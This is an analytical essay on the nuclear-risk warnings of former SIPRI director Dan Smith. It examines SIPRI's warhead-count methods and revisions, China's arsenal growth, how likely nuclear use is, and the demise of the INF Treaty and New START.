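# Dan Smith's warnings on nuclear arsenals and the erosion of arms control

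## Who Dan Smith is, how SIPRI counts warheads, and what arms control is for

Dan Smith is a peace researcher who directed the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) from 2015 to 2025. SIPRI publishes a yearly count of the world's nuclear weapons. In his last years there, Smith warned that the nuclear-armed states were adding to the weapons they could use while the treaties limiting those weapons fell apart. "We are now in one of the most dangerous periods in human history," he said in SIPRI's *Role of nuclear weapons grows as geopolitical relations deteriorate* (2024).

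Most of his earlier posts were in peace research and peacebuilding. He directed the International Peace Research Institute in Oslo from 1993 to 2001 and stayed on for two years as an adviser (World Economic Forum, *Dan Smith*). He then ran International Alert, a peacebuilding organisation, until 2015 (Planetary Security Initiative, *Dan Smith*). At SIPRI he served two five-year terms. When SIPRI (2025) named his successor, the former Egyptian diplomat Karim Haggag, the chair of its board credited Smith with widening the institute's research to new technologies, development and environmental change. His best-known sentence also concerns more than warheads, since he followed it in June 2024 by listing economic inequality and ecological disruption beside the arms race.

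### The Yearbook and the people who speak in its releases

SIPRI was founded in 1966, and its Yearbook dates from the end of that decade. Smith (2019) recalled in *Introduction* that the institute's first director wanted "a factual and balanced account of a controversial subject", namely the arms race and attempts to stop it. The institute still favours an outcome. On *World nuclear forces*, its web page about the counts, it gives its purpose as informed public discussion of how to control nuclear weapons and eventually eliminate them.

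Each June SIPRI launches the new edition of its Yearbook with a short press release of findings and quotations. In *Global nuclear arsenals are expected to grow as states continue to modernize* (2022), Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda comment on the trend in arsenals, and Smith comments on the danger of nuclear use. They divide the work in much the same way in the Yearbook itself, where Kristensen and Korda write the chapter with the warhead counts and Smith, as director, wrote introductory chapters on world security. Smith's statements are therefore his own judgement of numbers that other people produced.

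Kristensen and Korda work mainly at the Federation of American Scientists, which scientists set up in 1945 in response to the atomic bomb. Kristensen directs its Nuclear Information Project, and Korda works with him there. The Federation's *We're Entering a New Period, as Revealed by FAS Nuclear Arsenal Data* (2024) states that SIPRI's nuclear data derive from the project's research. Kristensen also co-writes the long-running Nuclear Notebook in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and in 2010 he explained that his SIPRI chapter rested on the same analysis. So when SIPRI, the Federation and the *Bulletin* agree on a number, they are all publishing the same estimate. In practice, an independent check has to come from a government.

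### How the estimates come about

Only the United States, Britain and France have ever stated the size of their arsenals. Kristensen and Korda have to infer the size of the other six nuclear-armed states' arsenals, and many details of all nine. In the account of their method that SIPRI published in 2021, they list budget papers, testimony to parliaments, treaty documents, declassified intelligence, press reports and commercial satellite images as sources. They also mention private conversations with officials and the occasional leak, so SIPRI's web page is not quite right to call the data exclusively open-source.

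Analysts often have to discount what these sources seem to show. A military agency may exaggerate an adversary's arsenal to win funding. Many missiles and aircraft can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, so more launchers need not mean more nuclear warheads. A satellite image may show a new silo or security fence, but not what is inside. Stocks of fissile material (the plutonium or highly enriched uranium at the core of a bomb) limit how many warheads a state could build, but states hold some of it in reserve and their bomb designs differ. Analysts who assume that Israel has turned all its material into weapons estimate that it has 200 to 400 warheads. Kristensen and Korda, working from leaked intelligence and from Israel's forces and strategy, put the number below 100.

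This caution can mislead too. In 2021 they noted that US agencies kept predicting that China would at least double its stockpile within a decade, and that many earlier predictions of that kind had proved exaggerated. The agencies were more accurate this time, as SIPRI's own figure for China has since risen from 350 in January 2022 to about 620 in January 2026, according to its *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

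### The categories, and one country's line

SIPRI sorts warheads by how close they are to use. The *total inventory* is everything a state has, including retired warheads that await dismantlement. The *military stockpile* leaves out the retired ones and covers the warheads that the armed forces intend to use, which is why SIPRI also calls them usable. Within the stockpile, *deployed warheads* sit on missiles or at bases with operational forces; the rest are in central storage and would need transport and loading first. (British governments often say "stockpile" when they mean the whole inventory, a steady source of confusion.)

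Some deployed warheads are also on *high operational alert*, ready for launch at short notice. SIPRI put their number at around 2,000 in January 2022, nearly all Russian or American. This category is the most loosely defined. The country tables have no column for it, and SIPRI's description of it has changed. *States invest in nuclear arsenals as geopolitical relations deteriorate* (2023) describes warheads on missiles or at bomber bases, which is almost the definition of "deployed", whereas the 2024 release mentions only warheads on ballistic missiles.

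The American entry for January 2022 is a useful example because *United States nuclear forces*, by Kristensen and Korda, builds it up weapon by weapon. The United States had 400 long-range missiles in silos, each with a single warhead, and another 400 warheads for them in storage. The same breakdown for submarines, bombers and shorter-range bombs gives the following figures, with those for stored warheads found by subtraction.

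| US warheads, January 2022 | Deployed | Stored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 944 | 976 | 1,920 |
| Long-range bombers | 300 | 488 | 788 |
| Non-strategic bombs | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| **Military stockpile** | **1,744** | **1,964** | **3,708** |
| Retired | | | 1,720 |
| **Total inventory** | | | **5,428** |

The first three rows list *strategic* weapons, which are long-range arms aimed at an adversary's homeland. *Non-strategic* weapons have shorter ranges and are meant for use on a battlefield or within a region. About half of the American non-strategic weapons were at NATO bases outside the United States.

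The United States could have deployed 400 of its stored warheads without building any new ones, because half of its silo-based missiles carried a type of warhead that allows two more to be added to each missile. This would have left the total stockpile unchanged at 3,708.

Building a warhead adds one to the inventory and dismantling a warhead takes one away, but retiring a warhead only moves it from the stockpile to the queue for dismantlement. If states dismantle old warheads faster than they build new ones, the inventory falls even while the stockpile grows. This happened during 2022. RFE/RL reported SIPRI's finding that the world inventory fell from 12,710 to 12,512, a drop of 198, while usable warheads rose by 86. The queue of retired warheads must therefore have shrunk by 284. By the figures in SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2023), the United States accounted for 184 of those, and its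 stockpile did not change. A fall in the world total therefore mainly reflects the dismantling of retired warheads.

### Revisions, checks and secrecy

Every edition's table carries a note that the new data replace all earlier SIPRI figures. An estimate can change between editions even when the arsenal hasn't. The estimate of American bomber weapons fell from 848 in the 2021 edition to 788 in the 2022 edition, although the United States had retired none; Kristensen and Korda had reassessed the number after the US government published new stockpile totals. A year later they moved 45 British warheads from "retired" to the stockpile because they now thought Britain would bring them back into service.

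By SIPRI's corrected estimates, the world's nuclear inventory shrank by 164 warheads between January 2024 and January 2025, from 12,405 to 12,241. A reader who compares the totals in the 2024 and 2025 releases, 12,121 and 12,241, will wrongly conclude that it grew by 120, because SIPRI later revised its estimate of retired American warheads. For January 2024, Kristensen and Korda, in *United States nuclear forces*, estimated 1,336 of them, 200 fewer than the year before. That July the US government released records showing that it had dismantled only 69 warheads in the latest year, as Gizmodo's *The U.S. Dismantled 69 Nukes Last Year* reported. SIPRI's next table, which the PIR Center's *Additional Infographics for Chapter 2* reproduces, raised the January 2024 figure to 1,620, adding 284 warheads to the world total for that date.

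Estimates of the stockpile, which Smith's warnings are mostly about, have been much more accurate. The US government disclosed 3,750 warheads for September 2020, 50 fewer than the Federation of American Scientists had estimated, according to the Federation's *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency*. It disclosed 3,748 for September 2023, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Declassified NNSA report shows a few more weapons in stockpile* (2024). SIPRI's estimate was 3,708. Both estimates were off by a little over 1 per cent.

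But nobody can run this test on Russia or China. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), a US think tank, devoted a monograph to what it sees as weaknesses in the Federation's estimates. Its preface asserts that Russia has gained numerical superiority, and its foreword warns that faulty counts could undermine deterrence. The American disclosures can't be used to check those claims. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2022) credited Russia with about 1,912 non-strategic warheads, close to the top of the range of 1,000 to 2,000 that the US Defense Intelligence Agency had given the year before. That counts against the suspicion that the estimates run low, but the agency's range is also an estimate, and the agency may have its own slant.

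Growing secrecy makes all of this harder. The United States withheld its stockpile figures in 2019 and 2020, released them in 2021, then withheld them again until 2024. Britain announced in 2021 that it would stop publishing figures for its operational warheads, and France said in March 2026 that it would no longer disclose the size of its arsenal. The loss of treaty data may be a bigger problem. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on US and Russian strategic weapons, the two governments regularly exchanged figures. In September 2021 the American figure was 1,389 deployed warheads, while SIPRI counted 1,644 strategic ones. Both totals include 1,344 warheads on missiles, but the treaty counted each of the 45 deployed bombers as one weapon, whereas SIPRI counted the 300 weapons stored at bomber bases. Analysts could reconcile the two totals exactly because the official figure was available. In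 2023 Russia suspended its participation and the United States stopped sharing and publishing its data, so later estimates could not be checked in this way.

Kristensen and Korda argue that secrecy also encourages rumour and worst-case planning, a problem arms control is supposed to relieve.

### What arms control does

*Arms control* means agreed limits on weapons and their use, with ways to check that each side complies. Its usual aim is *strategic stability*, in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race to build more weapons.

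A hypothetical case illustrates the two incentives. Suppose a surprise attack by one state would destroy 90 of its rival's 100 missiles. The ten survivors could still wreck the attacker's cities, so attacking would gain it nothing. But if the attacker had a defence that could shoot down ten missiles, it might hope to escape retaliation. The rival, knowing this, would have a reason to launch early in a crisis, before its missiles were destroyed. In calmer years, it would also have a reason to build more missiles so that more would survive an attack.

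Smith (2025) makes the same argument about real missile defences in *International stability, human security and the nuclear challenge*. He argues that a working defence would free its owner to use nuclear weapons, and that the prospect of one is already drawing investment into ways around it. He still thinks starting a nuclear war would be irrational, because it would be self-destruction even with better defences. The remaining risk, he writes, is that a war begins through error or misunderstanding.

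Treaties act on these incentives by limiting weapons and making compliance easier to check. New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (Saetren, 2018, *Is Trump killing nuclear arms control*), and inspections and data exchanges let each government check the other's compliance. The INF Treaty, the 1987 US–Soviet ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, also had a commission for hearing complaints. Squassoni (2018), in *Arms Control ‘Under Fire’*, describes the benefit as transparency, predictability and stability. A military planner who knows the limit on a rival's deployments, and can verify that the rival is keeping to it, has less reason to prepare for the worst case.

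The limits can be narrow, though. New START did not cover warheads in storage or non-strategic weapons, so the United States could hold 3,708 usable warheads and still comply. A country could have enlarged its stockpile without violating the treaty. Once the cap on deployed strategic warheads is gone, a country can also deploy more of them from storage without enlarging its stockpile.

*Disarmament* means reducing weapons with the aim of eliminating them. It overlaps with arms control, as when the INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, but a government can want caps and inspections while intending to keep its nuclear weapons for good. Smith (2018) wrote in *Are we heading for a new nuclear arms race?* that supporters of a treaty banning nuclear weapons think the decay of arms control strengthens the case for abolition, while opponents think it proves that the world is not ready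 for a ban.

Smith distinguished arms control from disarmament in June 2022, when he spoke of gains in both over the previous year. The same release listed the five-year extension of New START, which prolonged the existing limits without lowering them, and the entry into force of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain all oppose.

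## What Smith warned of from 2022 to 2025, and what the warhead counts show

The day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Smith told an interviewer that he did not think nuclear war was "a likely result of this crisis", though it was always possible and would be catastrophic (Ghana News Agency, *Nuclear war over Ukraine not likely, SIPRI chief says*, 2022). He also said that there had been no more dangerous situation since the Korean War of the early 1950s. In May, the Spanish magazine La Marea (2022) headlined another interview with his view that nuclear scenarios were improbable but not impossible.

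The warnings in SIPRI's June releases were stronger. In June 2022 Smith said that the risk of nuclear use "seems higher now than at any time since the height of the cold war", though he acknowledged "significant gains" in arms control and disarmament over the previous year. SIPRI also noted a joint statement of 3 January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, in which the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain affirmed that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

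In June 2023 Smith said that the world was "drifting into" one of the most dangerous periods in human history. He said the risks of miscalculation, misunderstanding or accident were "unacceptably high", with communication channels between nuclear-armed rivals closed or barely working. In June 2024 he said that "we are now in" that period and that "the abyss is beckoning". That year he also commented on the warhead numbers, which he had previously left to Kristensen and his colleagues. He called the yearly increases in operational warheads "extremely concerning" and expected them to continue and probably accelerate.

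Smith's last warning as director, in SIPRI's *Nuclear risks grow as new arms race looms* (2025), was that a new arms race was "gearing up" with more risk and uncertainty than the previous one. In DW's *Risk of nuclear war grows amid new arms race* (2025), he said his greatest worry about the arsenals was that their long reduction was ending.

In these statements, Smith claims that usable arsenals are growing, that nuclear use has become more likely, and that the period as a whole is exceptionally dangerous. SIPRI's counts can directly test only the first claim.

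### Are usable arsenals growing?

The table gives SIPRI's January estimates as it first published them each June.

| January | Total inventory | Military stockpile | Deployed | On high alert (approx.) | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12,705 | 9,440 | 3,732 | 2,000 | 350 |
| 2023 | 12,512 | 9,576 | 3,844 | 2,000 | 410 |
| 2024 | 12,121 | 9,585 | 3,904 | 2,100 | 500 |
| 2025 | 12,241 | 9,614 | 3,912 | 2,100 | at least 600 |
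| 2026 | 12,187 | 9,745 | 4,012 | 2,100–2,200 | about 620 |

The stockpile and the number of deployed warheads rise in every row, as Smith said. But subtracting one row from the next can give the wrong change, because SIPRI revises its earlier estimates. The published stockpile rises by 136 between January 2022 and January 2023, but SIPRI gave the increase as 86 because it had raised its January 2022 estimate by 50. The reclassified British warheads made up 45 of those 50.

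The latest increase, of 131 warheads during 2025, needs even more careful reading. It is the largest since the one just described, and 91 of the warheads are Russian. According to SIPRI, most of the Russian rise came from a reassessment of how many warheads Russia assigns to its non-strategic forces. Outside Russia the increase was 40: 20 in China, 10 in India and 10 in North Korea. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put the Russian stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, 200 more than SIPRI's estimate, and that difference is larger than any of the yearly changes in the world total.

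Comparing each country's first and last figures in the table is safer. The published world stockpile grew by 305 warheads in four years, or about 3 per cent. China's grew by 270, North Korea's by 40, India's by 30 and Pakistan's by 5, and the British reclassification added 45. The American and Russian figures together fell by 85. Revisions affect several of these numbers but are too small to change the main result, that China accounted for nearly all the net growth.

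Smith conceded much of this in his 2025 Yearbook chapter, where he wrote that only China and, on a much smaller scale, India had added to their usable weapons. He put their combined increase from 2024 to 2025 at 108 warheads, around 1 per cent of the world stockpile and fewer than the number that states had retired and dismantled. The published world total rose by 29 that year, so the estimates for the other states must have fallen by about 79 in total. His description fits that year better than the whole period, because SIPRI's estimate for North Korea rose from at most 20 assembled warheads in January 2022 to around 50 in January 2024.

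The first claim is correct about the world total, but not all nine arsenals are growing. There is also little sign so far of the acceleration that Smith expected in 2024. The stockpile rose by 29 warheads in the following year and, excluding the Russian revision, by somewhat more than 40 the year after.

He was forecasting over several years, though, and governments' plans do point to larger arsenals. Britain has raised its ceiling from 225 warheads to 260. President Macron announced in March 2026 that he had ordered an increase in the French arsenal. SIPRI expects both Russia and the United States to deploy more warheads now that New START has expired. Such forecasts are sometimes wrong. In 2020 the United States predicted a significant increase in Russia's non-strategic warheads, but by 2026 SIPRI had seen no sign of it.

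### China's build-up

SIPRI's estimate for China rose by 60 warheads in 2022, 90 in 2023 and 100 in 2024, but by only 20 in 2025. It would be rash to read much into the last figure. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimated in July that China had approximately 600 warheads, with more in production. That is slightly below SIPRI's figure for January. The same analysts produced both estimates, so a difference of 20 is probably within the rounding.

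The apparent growth of China's arsenal depends on the starting point. *U.S. Enters Unprecedented Three-Way Nuclear Rivalry With China and Russia* (Chin and Mandhana, 2026) describes an increase from the low 200s to around 600 warheads since the start of the decade, close to a tripling. SIPRI already put the arsenal at 350 in January 2021, and from there the increase is 77 per cent. Chin and Mandhana also report that China has nearly finished a uranium enrichment plant in Sichuan. Some American researchers think it will make material for weapons, which would end a four-decade pause.

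China has built launchers much faster than warheads. Satellite images showed more than 300 new missile silos under construction by early 2022. SIPRI estimates that by January 2026 China had more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. The US Defense Department assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields, but no public evidence shows nuclear warheads on them. Counting silos would therefore greatly overstate the arsenal. Even if China had 1,500 warheads by 2035, the highest projection SIPRI cites, its stockpile would be only about a third the size of Russia's or the United States' today.

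Analysts disagree about what China wants. Kristensen said in 2023 that the expansion was increasingly hard to reconcile with China's declared aim of keeping only the minimum force its security requires. Zhang (2026) draws on Chinese sources in *China's Nuclear Buildup* to argue against the common view in Washington that China is racing to match the American arsenal. He argues that Chinese leaders have always sized the force according to who they thought the main adversary was, and that the adversary has changed. If he is right, the build-up could stop well short of American numbers. But the warheads exist either way, and American planners will probably prepare for a China that seeks parity.

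Changes in readiness may affect the danger of nuclear use more than changes in the total number of warheads. China long kept its warheads apart from its missiles. SIPRI now thinks China may have about 34 warheads with operational forces, though it calls this estimate considerably uncertain. The US Defense Department says China is also building a warning system that would let it fire back before incoming missiles land. China's satellites can reportedly detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. Such a system makes a surprise attack on China less attractive, but it also creates a new way for a false alarm to start a war. In November 2025 China repeated its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, but a commander who believed a false warning would think the other side had already used them.

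### Has nuclear use become likelier?

Warhead counts do not measure the chance that somebody will use a nuclear weapon. The world had roughly 64,000 nuclear weapons in the mid-1980s, about five times as many as now, but this does not mean the risk has fallen by four-fifths. Smith's second claim needs evidence about crises, intentions and mistakes.

Russian threats are the most obvious evidence. Lewis (2022) explains in *How likely is the use of nuclear weapons by Russia?* that many people took a statement in President Putin's televised speech of 24 February 2022 as a threat to use nuclear weapons against NATO countries if they interfered in Ukraine. A month later his spokesman said that Russia could use nuclear weapons against an existential threat to the country. Russia held drills with tactical nuclear weapons near the Ukrainian border in May 2024, and that November it issued a revised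 doctrine that appeared to widen the circumstances in which it might use them. But a government can threaten nuclear use because it hopes to get its way without it, and threats intended to scare off Western support for Ukraine would look much the same whether or not Putin meant to carry them out.

The American intelligence estimates come closer to measuring the risk. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn 2026), a set of lecture slides by a Harvard specialist, reports that in 2022 US agencies saw a 50 per cent chance that Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. The risk by this route therefore also depended on how likely Ukrainian forces were to get that far. If that chance was one in ten, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the risk would have been 5 per cent, which is far below 50 but still alarming for a single year.

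Bunn compares this with President Kennedy's guess that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. Kennedy's estimate was unconditional and referred to a war, whereas the agencies were estimating the chance of any nuclear use, perhaps of a single weapon. Both figures are judgements rather than calculations from past cases, but taken at face value they still make 1962 the more dangerous year.

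The comparison with 1983 is harder. That September, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported five American missiles on their way, and the duty officer chose not to believe it. The danger came from faulty equipment at a time of high tension, and war could have started without any leader wanting it. In his 2022 statement, which he qualified with "seems", Smith did not specify whether "the height of the cold war" meant only 1962 or also the early 1980s. If he meant only 1962, he was ranking 2022 above 1983, and the evidence is too thin for that. If he included the early 1980s, he was claiming only that the risk was the highest for about four decades, which is much easier to accept.

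His warning of June 2023 was about this accidental kind of danger. A government with fewer contacts has fewer ways to find out that an alarming movement of forces is only an exercise. The United States suspended its strategic stability talks with Russia after the invasion, and Russia suspended its participation in New START a year later. But later in 2023 China and the United States agreed to resume contacts between their armed forces, as SIPRI recorded in the same release in which Smith said that the abyss was beckoning.

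The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 came after all but the last of these statements, and it supports both sides of the argument. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes how the conflict escalated within days to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. According to Bunn, two nuclear-armed states had never before fought with aircraft, missiles and drones on such a scale. India hit air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles, and Korda warned that such strikes, together with disinformation from third parties, had risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis. Pakistan could have mistaken an attack on one of those bases for an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces. Yet SIPRI also found that both governments took steps to avoid escalation. Fear of nuclear weapons may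 have helped to end the fighting.

The British historian Lawrence Freedman is among those who thought the alarm over Ukraine excessive. The Wikipedia article *Nuclear risk during the Russo-Ukrainian war (2022–present)* quotes his argument that, for Putin, nuclear use is "best kept for the most extreme contingencies", when the state's existence is in danger. Shannon Bugos of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, said in Fortune (2022) that the likelihood of use "remains low" but that the threat was still there.

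One reply is that Freedman's argument covers only deliberate use, not the accidents and false alarms that Smith warned of in 2023, and assumes that Putin will judge soberly what threatens the state. Bunn points out that leaders might see a limited nuclear strike as a way out of a devastating defeat and believe that the other side would be deterred from responding with nuclear weapons. The agencies' estimate about Crimea suggests that they took this possibility seriously.

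I think a better reply is that a low risk can still be far too high. Bunn notes that even a yearly chance of one in a thousand adds up over the long term. If the chance stayed at that level for a century, the chance of at least one nuclear use would be about 10 per cent. At one in a hundred a year, it would be about 63 per cent. So if the yearly risk rose tenfold, Freedman would still be right that use was unlikely in any given year, and Smith would be right that the increase mattered enormously. In February 2022 Smith himself had called nuclear war unlikely, and he did not retract that in his June statement.

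Four years would pass without nuclear use 99.6 per cent of the time at the lower of these rates and 96 per cent at the higher, so the absence of nuclear use since 2022 hardly favours either rate. The evidence does make it likely that the risk in 2022 was well above its level in the decades after the cold war. It is much less clear whether the risk kept rising through 2023 and 2024, when Smith's language grew stronger.

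### "One of the most dangerous periods in human history"

Smith's third claim depends only partly on nuclear weapons, and most of his argument would have held even if the stockpile had stayed level in 2023 and 2024. In 2023 he asked governments to calm geopolitical tensions, slow arms races and deal with environmental breakdown and rising world hunger. In 2024 he also named economic inequality.

In *International stability and human security in 2023*, Smith (2024) reports that armed conflicts were under way in 50 states that year, besides the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. World military spending grew for the ninth year running, to $2.44 trillion. The year was also the hottest on record, at about 1.5°C above the pre-industrial average. Smith argues that these problems feed one another. Climate change undermines the conditions for peace, and conflict makes it harder for states to agree on slowing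 climate change. The war in Ukraine also damaged food security in Africa. The fact that these problems make one another harder to solve might show that the period was exceptional, which a list of separate problems would not.

Some of Smith's own evidence is more reassuring. Military spending was 2.5 per cent of world output in 2024, down from 4.2 per cent in 1984 and 5.4 per cent in 1964. He used the comparison to warn that spending could rise much further, but it also shows how much more heavily armed the cold-war world was for its size. He acknowledged that human well-being has improved since the 1940s, though unevenly, and that China and the United States resumed cooperating on climate in 2023.

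He also cited the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had set at 90 seconds to midnight, the closest since the clock began in 1947. In 1991 it was at 17 minutes. The setting is the opinion of the *Bulletin*'s board, so it shows that other informed people shared Smith's alarm, but it is not a new measurement of the danger.

The larger difficulty is that Smith gave no way of weighing hunger, which is killing people now, against a nuclear war that may never happen. If danger means the worst that could happen, then every year since the superpowers built their large arsenals is among the most dangerous in human history, and his claim was as true of a quiet year like 1995 as it was of 2024. Comparing the mid-2020s with 1962 or 1983 would be more informative, but his broader list makes that harder, because ecological disruption has grown since then while nuclear arsenals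 have shrunk.

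## How Smith explained the end of the INF Treaty and New START

On 20 October 2018 President Trump told a political rally that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. Within days Smith wrote in an essay for SIPRI that the architecture of US–Russian nuclear arms control was "crumbling". He treated the announcement as a late stage in a years-long decline to which both governments had contributed.

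In Smith's account, the foundation of arms control was the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each side's defences against the other's missiles. Governments built four more agreements on it as the cold war ended, starting with the INF Treaty in 1987. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) held NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact to equal numbers of heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. START I, signed in 1991, cut strategic nuclear weapons. In the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of the same year, each government pledged, without a treaty, to eliminate short-range nuclear weapons on the understanding that the other would do the same.

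According to Smith, the nuclear agreements played a major part in reducing the world's inventory from some 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to 14,700 at the start of 2018. The steepest cuts came in the 1990s, soon after the agreements. But the cold war ended in the same years, and governments that feared each other less would probably have wanted fewer weapons anyway. Large cuts were also possible without a treaty, as the Presidential Initiatives showed. If good relations produced both the treaties and the cuts, the loss of the treaties is partly a symptom of the danger Smith warned about, not only a cause.

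Smith's account of the decline starts in 2002, when the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. The United States and Russia still signed another treaty on strategic weapons that year and New START in 2010, so Smith said only that the withdrawal "perhaps" presaged what followed. Russia effectively left the CFE Treaty in 2015, arguing that equal limits were no longer fair once five former Warsaw Pact states had joined NATO.

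### The INF dispute

The United States accused Russia of developing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, with a range of more than 500 km. Smith thought that Russia had probably adapted the Kalibr, a ship-launched missile, and combined it with the mobile launcher of the short-range Iskander system. The missile and the launcher were each legal separately. SIPRI's *Russian and US policies on the INF Treaty endanger arms control*, an essay from earlier in 2018, explains that the treaty even let a country test a sea-launched missile on land, provided it used a fixed launcher kept for testing. The Americans could therefore conceivably have misread a permitted test, or been objecting to a range that the missile could reach in theory but had never flown. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's senior arms control official, rejected the second possibility in 2015, saying that Russia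 had flight-tested the missile as a ground-launched system to the banned ranges.

Russia denied the charge and made three of its own, all of which the United States rejected. It said the United States used banned missiles as targets in missile defence tests, that some American armed drones were in effect cruise missiles, and that the launchers at Aegis Ashore, a missile defence site in Romania, could fire intermediate-range missiles. The last charge was the most substantial, because the treaty banned launchers for such missiles as well as the missiles themselves, and the Aegis Ashore launchers were essentially the ones that American warships use for Tomahawk cruise missiles.

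Russia also complained about procedure. In Russia's view, the United States should have used the treaty's complaints body, the Special Verification Commission, or other official channels before going public in July 2014. The commission did not meet between 2003 and November 2016, and the American concerns arose during that gap. Smith's 2018 essay reports this complaint without comment. In *International stability and human security in 2018*, Smith (2019) added two facts that weaken it. The Obama administration had already raised the matter with Russia in May 2013, and the commission made no progress when it did meet, in November 2016 and December 2017. He concluded that it was hard to know how much weight the complaint deserved.

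### Was Smith too even-handed?

Pavel Baev, a researcher at the Oslo institute that Smith once directed, responded within a week or so. In *The INF Treaty Demise*, Baev (2018) praised the essay as "very informative and thoughtful" but assigned the blame more firmly. He called the American argument about Russian violations solid. He wrote that the Kremlin had long wanted to be rid of the treaty but did not want to be seen ending it, so it provoked an American president known for breaking agreements.

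Smith's essay treats the American charge and the Russian counter-charges in much the same way, although the evidence behind them was not equal. In July 2018 NATO said only that a Russian violation was the "most plausible assessment", which Smith read as leaving room for manoeuvre. By December its foreign ministers supported the American finding of a "material breach", partly because the French and Dutch intelligence services reported that they had verified it independently. Smith recorded this in his 2019 chapter. He cited no comparable outside support for any of the Russian counter-charges, but still set them out as he had before.

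A Russian violation would explain why the United States had grounds to leave, but not why it left when it did, more than four years after first making the accusation in public. Baev adds that the treaty did nothing about China's missiles and that John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, regarded arms control as an undesirable constraint. European governments had hoped to use the dispute to put more pressure on Russia, and they believed that Washington never seriously tried to bargain. The violation was probably necessary for the treaty's collapse, but American choices also mattered, and Smith and Baev are closer on that point than they first appear.

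Smith also suggested why Russia might have wanted the missile. Russia first tested it in 2008, a year after the United States began negotiating with East European governments about missile defence sites, and he thought a connection "prima facie plausible", though impossible to prove. The earlier SIPRI essay found this explanation more compelling than two others, that Russia wanted to match the missiles of its southern and eastern neighbours or to offset NATO's conventional strength. Short-range Iskander missiles could hit the sites in Poland and Romania only from Kaliningrad, Russia's exposed territory on the Baltic, whereas a longer-range missile could do so from the Russian mainland. But the essay also noted that Russia had based the missiles at Elanskiy, in the middle of the country, a poor place from which to attack the sites. A missile that flew in 2008 was also probably in development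 before 2007, so the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 is a more likely original motive than the later plans for Eastern Europe.

The INF Treaty allowed either side to leave at six months' notice. Smith counted from Trump's speech and expected the treaty to be "a dead letter by April 2019", but the United States did not give formal notice until February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Later that month, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty had prohibited.

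His diagnosis changed with these events. In the 2019 Yearbook he wrote that a charge about a single weapon had grown into a "root-and-branch crisis" of arms control. A year later Smith (2020), in *International stability and human security in 2019*, called the crisis "chronic". He found no gains in nuclear arms control in 2019, some setbacks, and little effort to reverse them. But he thought the outcome was still open. If the two governments extended New START during 2020 and agreed on what should follow it, they would show that they accepted limits on their rivalry. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had informally kept to the limits of the 1979 SALT II treaty although it was never ratified, and that this restraint helped make the agreements of the later 1980s possible.

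### New START: extension, suspension and expiry

New START came into force on 5 February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed launchers, and 800 launchers in total, deployed or not. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the last limit was meant to stop either country from keeping spare launchers that would let it quickly exceed the other two limits. Inspectors could check that a missile carried the number of warheads its owner had declared.

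By 2018 Russia was also complaining about this treaty. The United States had converted some launchers to non-nuclear use to get under the limits, and Russia said it could not verify the conversions as the treaty required. It refused to start work on an extension until the two sides settled the matter. Smith reported the complaint without judging it. Some of the conversions were certainly reversible. Each American ballistic missile submarine has four converted launch tubes, and in July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for conversion work to be done after the treaty expired, although reopening the tubes would take months or years.

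Trump proposed a short extension of New START in late 2020, on condition that Russia accept new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, but Russia refused. President Biden then agreed with President Putin to extend it for the full five years the treaty allowed, shortly before it would have lapsed in February 2021. This was only half of what Smith had asked for, because the two governments extended the limits without agreeing on anything to follow them.

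In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. Before Russia would return, it wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine. It also wanted Britain and France included in future talks. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits, and the State Department found no large-scale breach of them. In its 2024 report, however, the department said Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year.

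Smith wrote in his 2025 Yearbook chapter that bilateral arms control was "almost over". He thought arms control might survive on different terms, but he saw no negotiations to renew or replace New START and no sign that either side wanted any. The last point was a little too pessimistic about Russia, because in September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for a year after it expired, much as the superpowers had once done with SALT II.

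The offer did not include inspections or exchanges of data. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the United States had still not formally replied when New START expired on 5 February 2026, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi had reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement at the last moment. On the day the treaty expired, Trump called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". His officials wanted it to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including non-strategic ones, and to deal with China's growing arsenal. China refused to take part. Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

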